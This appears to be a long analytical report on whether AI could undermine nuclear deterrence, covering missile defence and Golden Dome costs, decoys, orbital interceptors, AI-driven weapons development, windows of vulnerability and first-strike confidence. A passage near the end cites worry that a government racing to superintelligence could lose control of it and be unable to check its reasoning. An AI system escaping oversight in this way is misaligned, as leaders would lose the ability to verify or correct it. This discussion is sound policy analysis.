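Each British missile submarine carries a letter of last resort, which the captain can act on without any signal from home. Before opening it, the captain follows set procedures to judge whether the country has been destroyed. The letter may order retaliation, but its contents are secret, so an attacker can't know what the captain will do. Jamming every British transmitter would not cancel instructions already on board, but it might leave the captain unsure for some time about what had happened while the attacker kept searching for the submarine.

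## Stopping the missiles that survive

If the captain of a surviving submarine fires, the attacker can still try to shoot the missiles down. No existing defence could stop a full attack by Russia or China. But after a first strike, a defence would have to stop only the weapons the strike had missed.

### Why a weak defence can still matter

The United States has 44 interceptors to protect it from intercontinental missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each costs about $70 million and carries a "kill vehicle", which destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study co-chaired by the physicist Laura Grego, reports that these interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024.

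That 55 percent success rate would be far too low to stop a large attack, but it could be useful against a small one because the operators could fire several interceptors at each warhead. The table's figures apply to an attack without decoys in which each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others.

| Warheads arriving | Interceptors for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 99% chance of stopping all of them |
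| 11 | 4 | 63% chance of stopping all of them |
| 100 | Fewer than one | About 76 get through on average |

These figures overstate how well the defence would work. Eight interceptors with the same design flaw could all miss, and the tests were much easier than a war would be. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and the military timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target against a dark background. The study predicts that the system will perform poorly in battle, a judgment Grego repeated in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, but says only that the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

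The study looked at attacks by one to ten North Korean missiles, not at a first strike on a great power. But China might retaliate with about ten missiles after a fairly successful first strike against it, and its missiles would probably carry better countermeasures than North Korean ones.

China and Russia have reason to see American defences as part of an offensive plan. The American Physical Society notes that if the United States adds its ship-based interceptors to the 44 on land, its interceptors will far outnumber the missiles China could expect to have left after an American first strike. American law used to call for defence against a "limited" missile attack, but Congress removed that word in 2016. New weapons take a decade or more to build, so Chinese and Russian planners have to guess what American defences will look like in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst.

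### Three chances to intercept

A missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, called the boost phase. The bright exhaust is easy to see, and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit could stop them all. But to reach the missile in time, an interceptor launched from land, a ship or an aircraft generally has to start within about 500 kilometres of the point where it will hit.

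North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns out after about 170 seconds. The study found no safe position from which even a fast interceptor could protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched in the north of the country. Russia and China can launch from much deeper inland, so an attacker would probably need interceptors in orbit to hit their missiles in the boost phase.

During the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That may give the defender time to try a second intercept if the first fails, but decoys also work best during this phase.

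In the terminal phase, the warhead falls back through the atmosphere in under a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be close to the target, so each site protects only a small area. The retaliating state can aim at a city that has no interceptors nearby.

Success against shorter-range missiles is a poor guide to how well defences would stop intercontinental ones. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 of its ballistic missiles flew properly, and Israeli and American defences stopped between 60 and 80 percent of them. But Iran had given advance warning, and its missiles flew at about three kilometres a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than seven. *Golden Dome*, an assessment by the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that Israel's record does not show that a national American shield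 would work.

### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender sees a cloud of objects that includes the warhead, the rocket's last stage, debris and perhaps dozens of decoys. The state that fired the missile can make balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. It can also hide the warhead inside a balloon, or make every object look different so that the warhead doesn't stand out.

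An interceptor's kill vehicle first detects the warhead and any decoys as points of light about a minute before impact, and can't distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. As of 2021, no American test had included complex countermeasures. Any decoys in the tests were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart.

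A first strike reduces the number of missiles but not the number of decoys each surviving missile carries. Suppose five missiles survive, each with one warhead and ten convincing decoys. The defender would face 55 objects and need 220 interceptors to fire four at each, which is five times as many as the United States has.

AI might help tell warheads from decoys by combining radar and infrared readings from the whole flight and noticing small differences in how objects spin or cool. Current kill vehicles can receive little information from other sensors after launch, though a new interceptor should improve this. Training the software is a harder problem. There would be few examples of the enemy's decoys to train it on, partly because the enemy can test some of them, such as balloons that enclose a warhead, indoors and out of sight.

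A retaliating state could also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, making it hard for radars to track anything inside or behind it.

### How many orbiting interceptors are in range

Interceptors in orbit can reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, but most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. If an interceptor can reach a missile up to a distance r away, it covers a circle with an area of about πr². The earth's surface has an area of 4πR², where R is the earth's radius. If the interceptors are spread evenly, the fraction in range of a given launch is therefore about

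f = r² / 4R²

The American Physical Society estimates that a space-based interceptor could reach North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 from about 1,000 kilometres away. Given an Earth radius of 6,371 kilometres, about 0.6 percent of the interceptors in orbit, or one in 160, would be within reach at any given time. Analysts call the number in orbit for each one within reach, here 160, the absentee ratio.

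A constellation of 160 interceptors would have one in range on average, but sometimes two and sometimes none. The study estimates that the United States would need at least 400 to guarantee that at least one is always in range. This estimate assumes that every interceptor works and the missile uses no countermeasures.

| Missiles launched together | Liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | Solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | Hwasong-18, with 30 seconds to decide |
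|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A solid-fuel missile burns out sooner than a liquid-fuel one, leaving a space-based interceptor about half as long to reach it. In half the time, an interceptor can travel roughly half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the defender needs about four times as many interceptors. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) also find in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that burn time largely determines the size of the constellation. Their estimates range from several thousand interceptors to tens of thousands. They call the first launch only a "down payment" because satellites in low orbits fall back to earth and need replacing.

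The last column of the table includes half a minute to check that the launch is real. Skipping that check would be dangerous in peacetime, but a state that had just carried out a first strike would expect retaliation and might let the system fire automatically. Machine learning might save further seconds by working out a missile's path sooner, but the American Physical Society says nobody has yet measured how many.

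Retaliatory missiles would also be easier to stop if their launches were widely spaced, because new interceptors move into range about every 200 seconds and the defender could deal with the launches one at a time. If a first strike had cut off the victim's commanders from one another, the surviving crews might well fire at different times. A submarine's missiles would be much harder to stop, because it could fire many of them from one place in quick succession.

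Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the study's ratios, these could engage about 250 liquid-fuel missiles or 60 solid-fuel ones launched together from one region. If the interceptors worked, they could stop many plausible retaliatory attacks.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to include interceptors in orbit. Trump first said it would cost $175 billion and be fully working before January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in March 2026 that it would cost $185 billion over ten years.

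In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for the orbiting interceptors. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reported.

CBO based its estimate on a system it designed itself, because the Pentagon had not published a design. It assumed 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is 780 interceptors per missile, which falls between the American Physical Society's figures for liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles. CBO also included three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Even this system would probably fail against an all-out attack, according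 to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the Pentagon's plans, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on them. In September 2026 he gave the first public details, reported in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The programme will prioritise stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, will add new technology.

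This is much more modest than Trump's original order, but it may not reassure China. A defence designed to stop a small attack by North Korea could also be used against the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

It is unclear whether the United States will build the orbiting layer. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein told Congress that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. In November, Senate appropriators proposed deep cuts to a $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a bill that is still a draft (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The White House wants permission to spend $5 billion more on the programme under a stopgap budget (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*). The programme's deputy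 director, Marcia Holmes, says work is continuing with money already committed (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Pimpale illustrates it with hypothetical round numbers. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every $1 spent on missiles and loses the arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend only 10 cents for every $1 spent on missiles.

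Pimpale's example assumes one interceptor for each missile. The table extends it to cases where the defender fires more.

| Interceptors fired | Defender's cost per $1 of missiles, at $10 million per interceptor | At $100,000 per interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| One per missile | $10 | $0.10 |
| Four per missile | $40 | $0.40 |
| Four at the warhead and at each of ten decoys | $440 | $4.40 |

Good decoys could therefore make even a very cheap interceptor a losing investment. Orbiting interceptors are at a further disadvantage because most are out of range when missiles are launched. If the defender needs 400 in orbit for each missile in a salvo, it spends $40 for every $1 of missiles, even if each interceptor costs only $100,000. The gap is far wider at realistic prices. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, and that the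 United States would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to counter it.

If a first strike destroys 95 percent of the victim's missiles, the victim has to build 20 missiles for each one that survives, so all the costs in the table fall to a twentieth. The bottom row becomes $22 and $0.22, and the 400 orbiting interceptors would cost the defender $2 for every $1 of missiles instead of $40. These figures leave out the cost of the strike itself, which would be enormous. But they show why a state that planned to strike first might find it worth buying a defence that would be a waste of money on its own.

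### Which costs AI could cut

Cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, while Pimpale forecasts about a tenfold reduction for military equipment. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, so the defender would spend $1 for every $1 of missiles before allowing for misses or decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would require AI to reduce more than the cost of office work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Most of that money pays for work that AI might automate. But even if AI made all of it free, costs would fall only two- to threefold, because the other 31 to 51 percent goes to expenses such as welding, assembly, launch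 operations, materials and bought-in parts.

Pimpale answers that parts are expensive largely because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing, spread over few units. This reasoning is good for electronics but weaker for rocket motors and propellant. Flight tests of the existing American interceptors cost $200 million to $300 million each. AI could help engineers choose which tests to run, but a defence that has to work the first time would still need many tests.

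Cheaper rockets alone would not be enough either. Earlier studies estimated that a constellation of 1,300 to 2,000 orbiting interceptors would cost between $264 billion and $831 billion, according to C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Launches accounted for $116 billion to $335 billion of that, so even free launches would leave more than half the cost. Commercial companies have also made satellites much cheaper, but the American Physical Society says no Pentagon programme has achieved similar savings across a whole system.

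If AI did cut costs tenfold, though, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would become affordable. CBO's figures imply a cost of roughly $92 million per orbiting interceptor over 20 years, including operations, or about $9 trillion for 100,000. A tenfold reduction would cut this to about $920 billion, or $46 billion a year. The United States already spends at least $10 billion a year on missile defence and could probably fund the rest if it thought the system would work. Lair and colleagues doubt that it would, because they think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

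### Ways round a missile shield

A rival can also choose weapons that avoid the shield. An ordinary warhead follows a predictable path through space, so an interceptor can aim for where it will be. A hypersonic glide vehicle separates from its rocket and flies lower, turning as it moves through the upper atmosphere, so interceptors designed to hit warheads in space are poorly suited to stopping it. Russia has announced glide weapons, and China reportedly tested one in 2021 that first went into orbit. But an orbiting interceptor could hit the rocket before it releases the glider, and a glider in a silo is as vulnerable to a first strike as any other weapon there.

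Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean. Missile interceptors cannot stop it, so a defender would have to find it underwater, with many of the same sensors used to find submarines. Poseidon would take much longer than a missile to arrive, but that matters little for retaliation. To survive the first strike, it would have to be at sea already or escape from port. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik. The American Physical Society notes that a state could also fire short-range missiles from ships near the American coast.

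A state might even hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory before a war. Ukraine showed in June 2025 that a country can smuggle many weapons past an enemy's air defences. Its security service hid more than 100 small drones in lorries, had them driven close to air bases deep inside Russia, and launched them at parked bombers. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. Russia's air defences did little to stop the drones because they took off so close to their targets.

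Smuggling a nuclear weapon would be far more dangerous. Ukraine was already at war and risked losing only some cheap drones. A state that hid nuclear weapons abroad as a deterrent would have to do it in peacetime and leave them there for years, trusting the people who guarded them. If the rival found one, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin. The weapons would also deter a first strike only if the rival knew or suspected they were there, which would give it a strong reason to search.

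## How a lead in AI research could become a lead in weapons, and for how long

Missile shields take years to build, and so do the weapons that get round them. If one state could design and build much faster than its rival, it might find a way to disarm the rival and use it before the rival had an answer. Pimpale thinks AI could make this possible in three steps:

- AI takes over most of the engineering and office work in military projects;
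- costs fall for the state with the best AI, while its rival's costs stay the same;
- the leading state can then afford several huge programmes at once, such as radar satellites, underwater drones and orbiting interceptors, each aimed at a different part of the rival's arsenal.

Better robots would cut costs further, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

### How much cheaper weapons could become

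Pimpale bases the savings partly on the accounts of two rocket companies that spend heavily on research. But both were developing larger rockets at the time, so research was probably a bigger share of their costs than it would be in steady production. Firefly Aerospace spent about $200 million on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $160 million (Firefly Aerospace, 2026).

Development is a smaller share of the cost of a weapon that a state builds in huge numbers. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop and $1 million to make. If the state builds 1,000 of them, each costs $11 million including development, and AI that made development free would cut that by 91 percent. If it builds 100,000, each costs $1.1 million, and the same AI would save only 9 percent.

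Pimpale's argument is therefore more convincing for satellites built by the dozen than for 100,000 interceptors. Rocket Lab (2026) has an $816 million contract to design and build 18 missile-tracking satellites for the Pentagon, or about $45 million each, and engineering could plausibly account for much of that. Military products also cost more because they need more paperwork than commercial ones and their engineers need security clearances, which raises wages. AI might reduce these extra costs. Pimpale points out that a government would have to clear an AI only once and could then run as many copies as it liked.

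Pimpale also cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and co-authors, which ranks aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. A high score means AI can do many of an industry's tasks, but the industry's products may still be expensive.

Whether one state could afford several of these programmes at once depends on how much AI cuts their costs. If AI cut costs tenfold, 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $46 billion a year, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome. But even if research and administration were free, the two rocket companies' costs would fall at most two- or threefold. With a saving of that size, the interceptors would cost roughly $150 billion to $230 billion a year. The Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion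 in 2025, according to Pruet and colleagues. The satellites and drones would cost extra, and all the programmes would compete for the same factories and launch sites.

### How far apart the leaders are

Costs can fall for just one side only if the other side lacks comparable AI. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike of this kind. The gap between their AI capabilities is currently a matter of months.

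The estimates in the table come from several sources. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of ability. CAISI (2026) is the American government's centre for testing AI. The AI Security Institute is the British equivalent, and The Decoder reports its estimates. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. Some of the estimates compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. These are a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

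| What was compared | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, British government estimate for early 2025 | 6–10 months | The Decoder |
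| Open and closed models, later British government estimate | 4–7 months | The Decoder |
| Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 goes further and describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, Business Today (2026) reported. The AI Index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. The choice of tests affects the measured gap. Open models do worse on private tests, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions that are already public.

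The gap also varies by subject. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was well behind the best models at cyber tasks. These figures exclude the stronger models that companies have built but not released.

A lead of a few months gives a country a large cost advantage only if costs are falling very fast. Suppose AI eventually cuts the cost of a weapon tenfold for both countries, at a steady rate, but one country starts later. The table shows how many times the leader's cost that country would pay for the same weapon while costs are still falling.

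| Lag | Costs fall tenfold over 10 years | Costs fall tenfold over 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 14 months | 1.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 10 times |

Pimpale's example, in which one side's interceptors become a hundred times cheaper while the other side's missiles cost the same as before, requires a much longer lag than current measurements show. Pimpale expects the gap to grow, however. Companies have stayed close partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, and governments may stop this. Better AI may also speed up the leader's AI research. But Pimpale is unsure which country will lead, and thinks a longer race would favour China because of its industrial capacity.

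Leaks can shorten a lead. A developer can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company behind Kimi of distilling one of Anthropic's models.

The gap could be wider for nuclear states with no AI industry of their own. Pimpale expects Russia to use open models several years behind the best models overall. But the best open models are now only months behind, so Russia's main difficulties may be getting enough chips to run them and deciding whether its military can trust foreign software.

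A lead on benchmarks can also disappear before it produces a weapon. If American AI is seven months ahead but the Pentagon takes four years to turn a new ability into a working weapon, while China takes three, China gets the weapon five months earlier. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

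### How soon, and what slows it down

Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, when AI would do most programming and nearly all routine office work. In 2026, Pimpale estimated that AI could handle software tasks of about an hour with 80 percent accuracy, and expected it to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. AI has progressed faster than Pimpale expected, and by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

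AI has also begun to make discoveries in mathematics and physics, although Pimpale reported a common view that it had deep knowledge but lacked creativity.

Progress in designing hardware is harder to judge, because an underwater drone has to be tested at sea, while a computer can check a proof. Pimpale also judged AI to be much weaker at visual tasks and physical reasoning than at coding and mathematics. People rarely write down everyday physical reasoning, so AI has had little data to learn it from. Pimpale expects AI companies to pay for such data if the ability becomes valuable, and notes that stronger models tend to improve in many areas at once.

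Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to build what it needs for a disarming strike (to "break out"). If AI good enough for Pimpale's plan arrives in 2028, a breakout could come between 2030 and 2033. But capable AI could arrive early in both countries and leave neither with much of a lead. The two-year figure looks too low, because Pimpale says that missile defence makes the whole plan viable and that building it would take three to five years.

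AI can't shorten a project much if it speeds up only some of the work. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a ten-year weapons project involves six years of design, software and paperwork and four years of building and testing, AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to four. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

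Rocket Lab's new rocket, Neutron, shows how physical testing can delay a project. In early 2025 the company planned to launch it in the second half of that year. A first-stage tank then failed in a test, and by February 2026 the company had moved the launch to the last quarter of 2026. AI might predict some failures of this kind and speed up the redesign, but the company would still have to build and test another tank. Pimpale acknowledges a similar problem in factories. Much of the knowledge needed to make thousands of reliable interceptors isn't written down, so workers learn it on the job and AI can't simply read it.

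Military buying is slower still. GAO, the agency that audits the American government for Congress, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a new capability. A faster route is meant to take five years, but some programmes have entered it with technology that wasn't ready. Firefly says its subsidiary SciTec became the first new lead contractor for missile-warning ground systems in 50 years. AI could write much of the paperwork, and a government that badly wanted a weapon could skip some steps. But to break out in two to five years, the Pentagon would have to run several very large programmes at least twice as fast as it now runs an average one.

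### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, imagine that AI speeds up military science, so that by 2030 undersea sensing is progressing ten times as fast as before. By 2040 it would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last one went on its first patrol, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that boat retired.

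This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and a tenfold speedup would be hard to achieve. Under Amdahl's law, even if AI did everything else instantly, the whole field could move ten times as fast only if no more than a tenth of the work still went at the old speed. Sea trials need ships and crews, and they may have to wait for the right season because background noise changes so much through the year. Researchers could run more trials at once or replace some with simulations, but simulations are only as good as the measurements they are based on.

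Faster research also doesn't guarantee much longer detection ranges. Pruet and colleagues give the example of higher-temperature superconductors, which AI might help discover and which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. But a submarine's magnetic signal fades so fast with distance that a detector would have to be 1,000 times as sensitive to extend its range from one kilometre to ten, and it would also pick up more magnetic noise. Even with the ten-kilometre range that Stefanick assumed, the ten hunting submarines needed months to find five boats.

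The OpenAI paper also raises the question of whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power would make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The companies that reach new levels of AI first have generally spent the most on computing, but others have followed soon after. More computers would let a country run more AI researchers, though they would still have to share the same laboratories and test ranges. A country could also spend too much on computing and fall behind in something else.

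Total computing power may be a poor measure of military strength because private companies own much of it. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI work a country's computers can do and how long its government would need to redirect them in an emergency.

### How long the window stays open

A new capability is most useful to an attacker in the period before the defender has countered it, known as the window of vulnerability. Three lengths of time determine how long it lasts. Suppose the attacker fields the capability A years after starting work, the defender notices the project D years after it starts, and the defender then needs a further R years to field a countermeasure. The window lasts

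D + R − A

years. If the result is zero or less, the countermeasure is ready in time and the window never opens. The figures in these three cases are illustrative.

| Case | A | D | R | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking satellites, slow countermeasure | 3 | 1 | 4 | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Hidden software | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Year 0.5 | Year 3 | 2.5 years |
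| Tracking satellites, cheap decoys | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Never | – | None |

The same satellites, used in the first and last cases, give the attacker a two-year window if the defender has to build something elaborate, such as more submarines, and no window if decoys are enough. Hidden software gives the longest window, mainly because the defender takes two years to notice it. If the defender found it after three months, the window would shrink to nine months, and the attacker might not know it had shrunk.

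If an attacker needs several capabilities at once, being able to afford them all is not enough, because their windows must also overlap. If it starts the satellites and the software together, the software window closes in year 3, just as the satellite window opens. Starting the software two and a half years later would make both ready in year 3. Adding missile defence makes the timing harder. If interceptors took four years to build, and the rival noticed after one year and needed three more to add enough missiles, the missile defence window would never open.

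Openly announced programmes give the defender the most time. Golden Dome has been public from the start, and its second stage is due about ten years after President Trump ordered the programme. Russia and China could start responding immediately, so any response that takes them less than a decade will be ready in time.

AI could make D longer for some projects. Pruet and colleagues wonder whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre, where a rival could see very little. In the past, big advances took many people and a lot of money, which gave other countries some warning. Rivals would still notice hundreds of new satellites, but Pimpale suggests an attacker could disguise their purpose, for example by passing off orbiting nuclear weapons as data centres in space. Putting nuclear weapons in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and a single spy could expose the deception.

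The formula covers only one round, and Pimpale expects the side with better AI to win later rounds by beating each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next. If the attacker takes one year to beat a countermeasure and the defender takes four years to build a new one, the defender is exposed for four years out of every five. If the attacker takes three years and the defender six months, the defender is exposed for about 14 percent of the time. In both cases, a defender that starts on the next countermeasure before the attacker has beaten the last one would be exposed for less time.

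How suddenly AI improves also matters. Pruet and colleagues argue that if its abilities grow gradually as countries spend more on it, a state that is behind has time to adapt and little reason to do anything drastic. If they jump at some threshold, a small lead could briefly give a large advantage. In military planning, for example, some traps are visible only to someone who looks far enough ahead, so a side whose AI looks slightly further could set traps that its rival can't see. AI might also be "spiky", or far ahead in a few areas and ordinary in others. Cyber operations are the obvious candidate for such a lead, and cyber capabilities also take the least time to build.

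### If superintelligence outruns every defence

Some people expect AI to far surpass good engineers, perhaps very quickly. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so progress accelerates only if the AI doing the research improves faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20 percent less time than the one before, and 26 years if each took 20 percent more.

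Participants at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, saw automated AI research as a possible source of "major strategic surprise" but disagreed about how likely that was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Forecasts have since shortened, and many people now expect AI of that kind within a decade.

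*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies the idea to nuclear weapons. It argues that during the Cold War, each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to adjust. The outcome might have been different if the United States had had a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could put one country at least that far ahead. On this view, a nuclear deterrent only gives a state time, which is useful only if the state's own AI can improve its forces.

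The same lead in months would be a larger advantage if research sped up. If research moved ten times as fast, a country seven months ahead would have weapon designs almost six years ahead, measured at today's pace. But it would still have to build them, and if that took three years, its rival would reach the same designs long before the first weapons were ready and could start on countermeasures.

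The argument is much stronger if AI also speeds up construction, for instance with robots that build more robot factories. If the tracking satellites took three months to field instead of three years, the attacker would have a 15-month window before even the cheap decoys were ready, since those take a year and a half. Only a defender that had deployed its decoys in advance would be safe throughout.

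Rendall and colleagues collect several reasons a lead in AI might not become a lead in weapons. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Others think that spies would steal any breakthrough before the leader could exploit it, or that new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production. The espionage argument fits the record so far, since rivals have caught up within months. It would be weaker if the leader kept its best models secret or if a few months were enough to exploit a breakthrough.

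Rendall and colleagues are wary of both sides of the debate over whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They compare people trying to answer that question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's countermeasures would hold, but it isn't evidence that any particular weapon would work. A superintelligence would still face the physical limits that make a quiet submarine hard to detect. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also expresses doubt that a large lead would make a first strike safe enough to try, and argues that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has AI of its own.

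Rendall and colleagues worry more that a government racing to build superintelligence would lose control of it. Even if the government kept control, its experts might be unable to check the AI's reasoning, and its leaders would then have to rely on the AI's prediction that a first strike would succeed.

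## How sure an attacker could be, and whether it would act

An AI system might forecast that a first strike would succeed, but a leader would still have to decide whether to believe it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. To do that, the AI would have to have overcome every Chinese countermeasure. Even a president who accepted the claim might hesitate to act on it by launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

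### The case that AI can't make an attacker confident

James Fearon sets out this case in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar argument in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. All three refer to *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by Edward Geist. The argument has four premises:

- a leader would attack only if nearly certain of preventing serious retaliation;
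- thousands of separate steps would have to go right at almost the same time;
- nobody can test the whole attack beforehand, so nobody can measure its chance of success;
- the victim can act at random and plant false evidence, so even excellent data may mislead.

If these premises hold, better AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed without ever making a leader sure that it would. How much certainty a leader would demand is a political question, since a leader willing to lose a city or two would need less. The claims about complexity, testing and deception are technical, and some are much stronger than others.

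### Thousands of steps

Fearon counts thousands of tasks in a disarming strike, from reading sensors to guiding missiles. The targets could include buried stores of spare weapons. Automating the tasks people now do would remove some human error but add hardware and software that could also fail.

The table shows the chance that every step works, if each step is essential and the failures are independent.

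| Chance that each step works | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An attacker can improve these odds with backups. If two independent systems can each do a job 99 percent of the time, at least one will work 99.99 percent of the time. Giving every step such a backup would raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps from practically zero to 90 percent. The number of steps therefore matters less than how many of them have no backup. Planners can assign a spare missile to a silo, but they have no backup if they lose the element of surprise.

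Fearon adds that an attacker can't be sure its own systems are sound. If both sides are good at hacking, the victim may have planted flaws in the attacker's networks, and these might appear only when the attack begins. Fearon thinks this mutual doubt could be a mild force for peace. This doubt would do less to restrain a state whose AI was far enough ahead to find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its rival's networks.

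### No full rehearsal

Engineers can find and fix faults in a national air traffic system, which has thousands of parts, because it runs every day. A disarming strike would also have thousands of parts, but it would happen only once. An attacker would need about 299 successful trials in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the attack works at least 99 percent of the time, and it can't run any.

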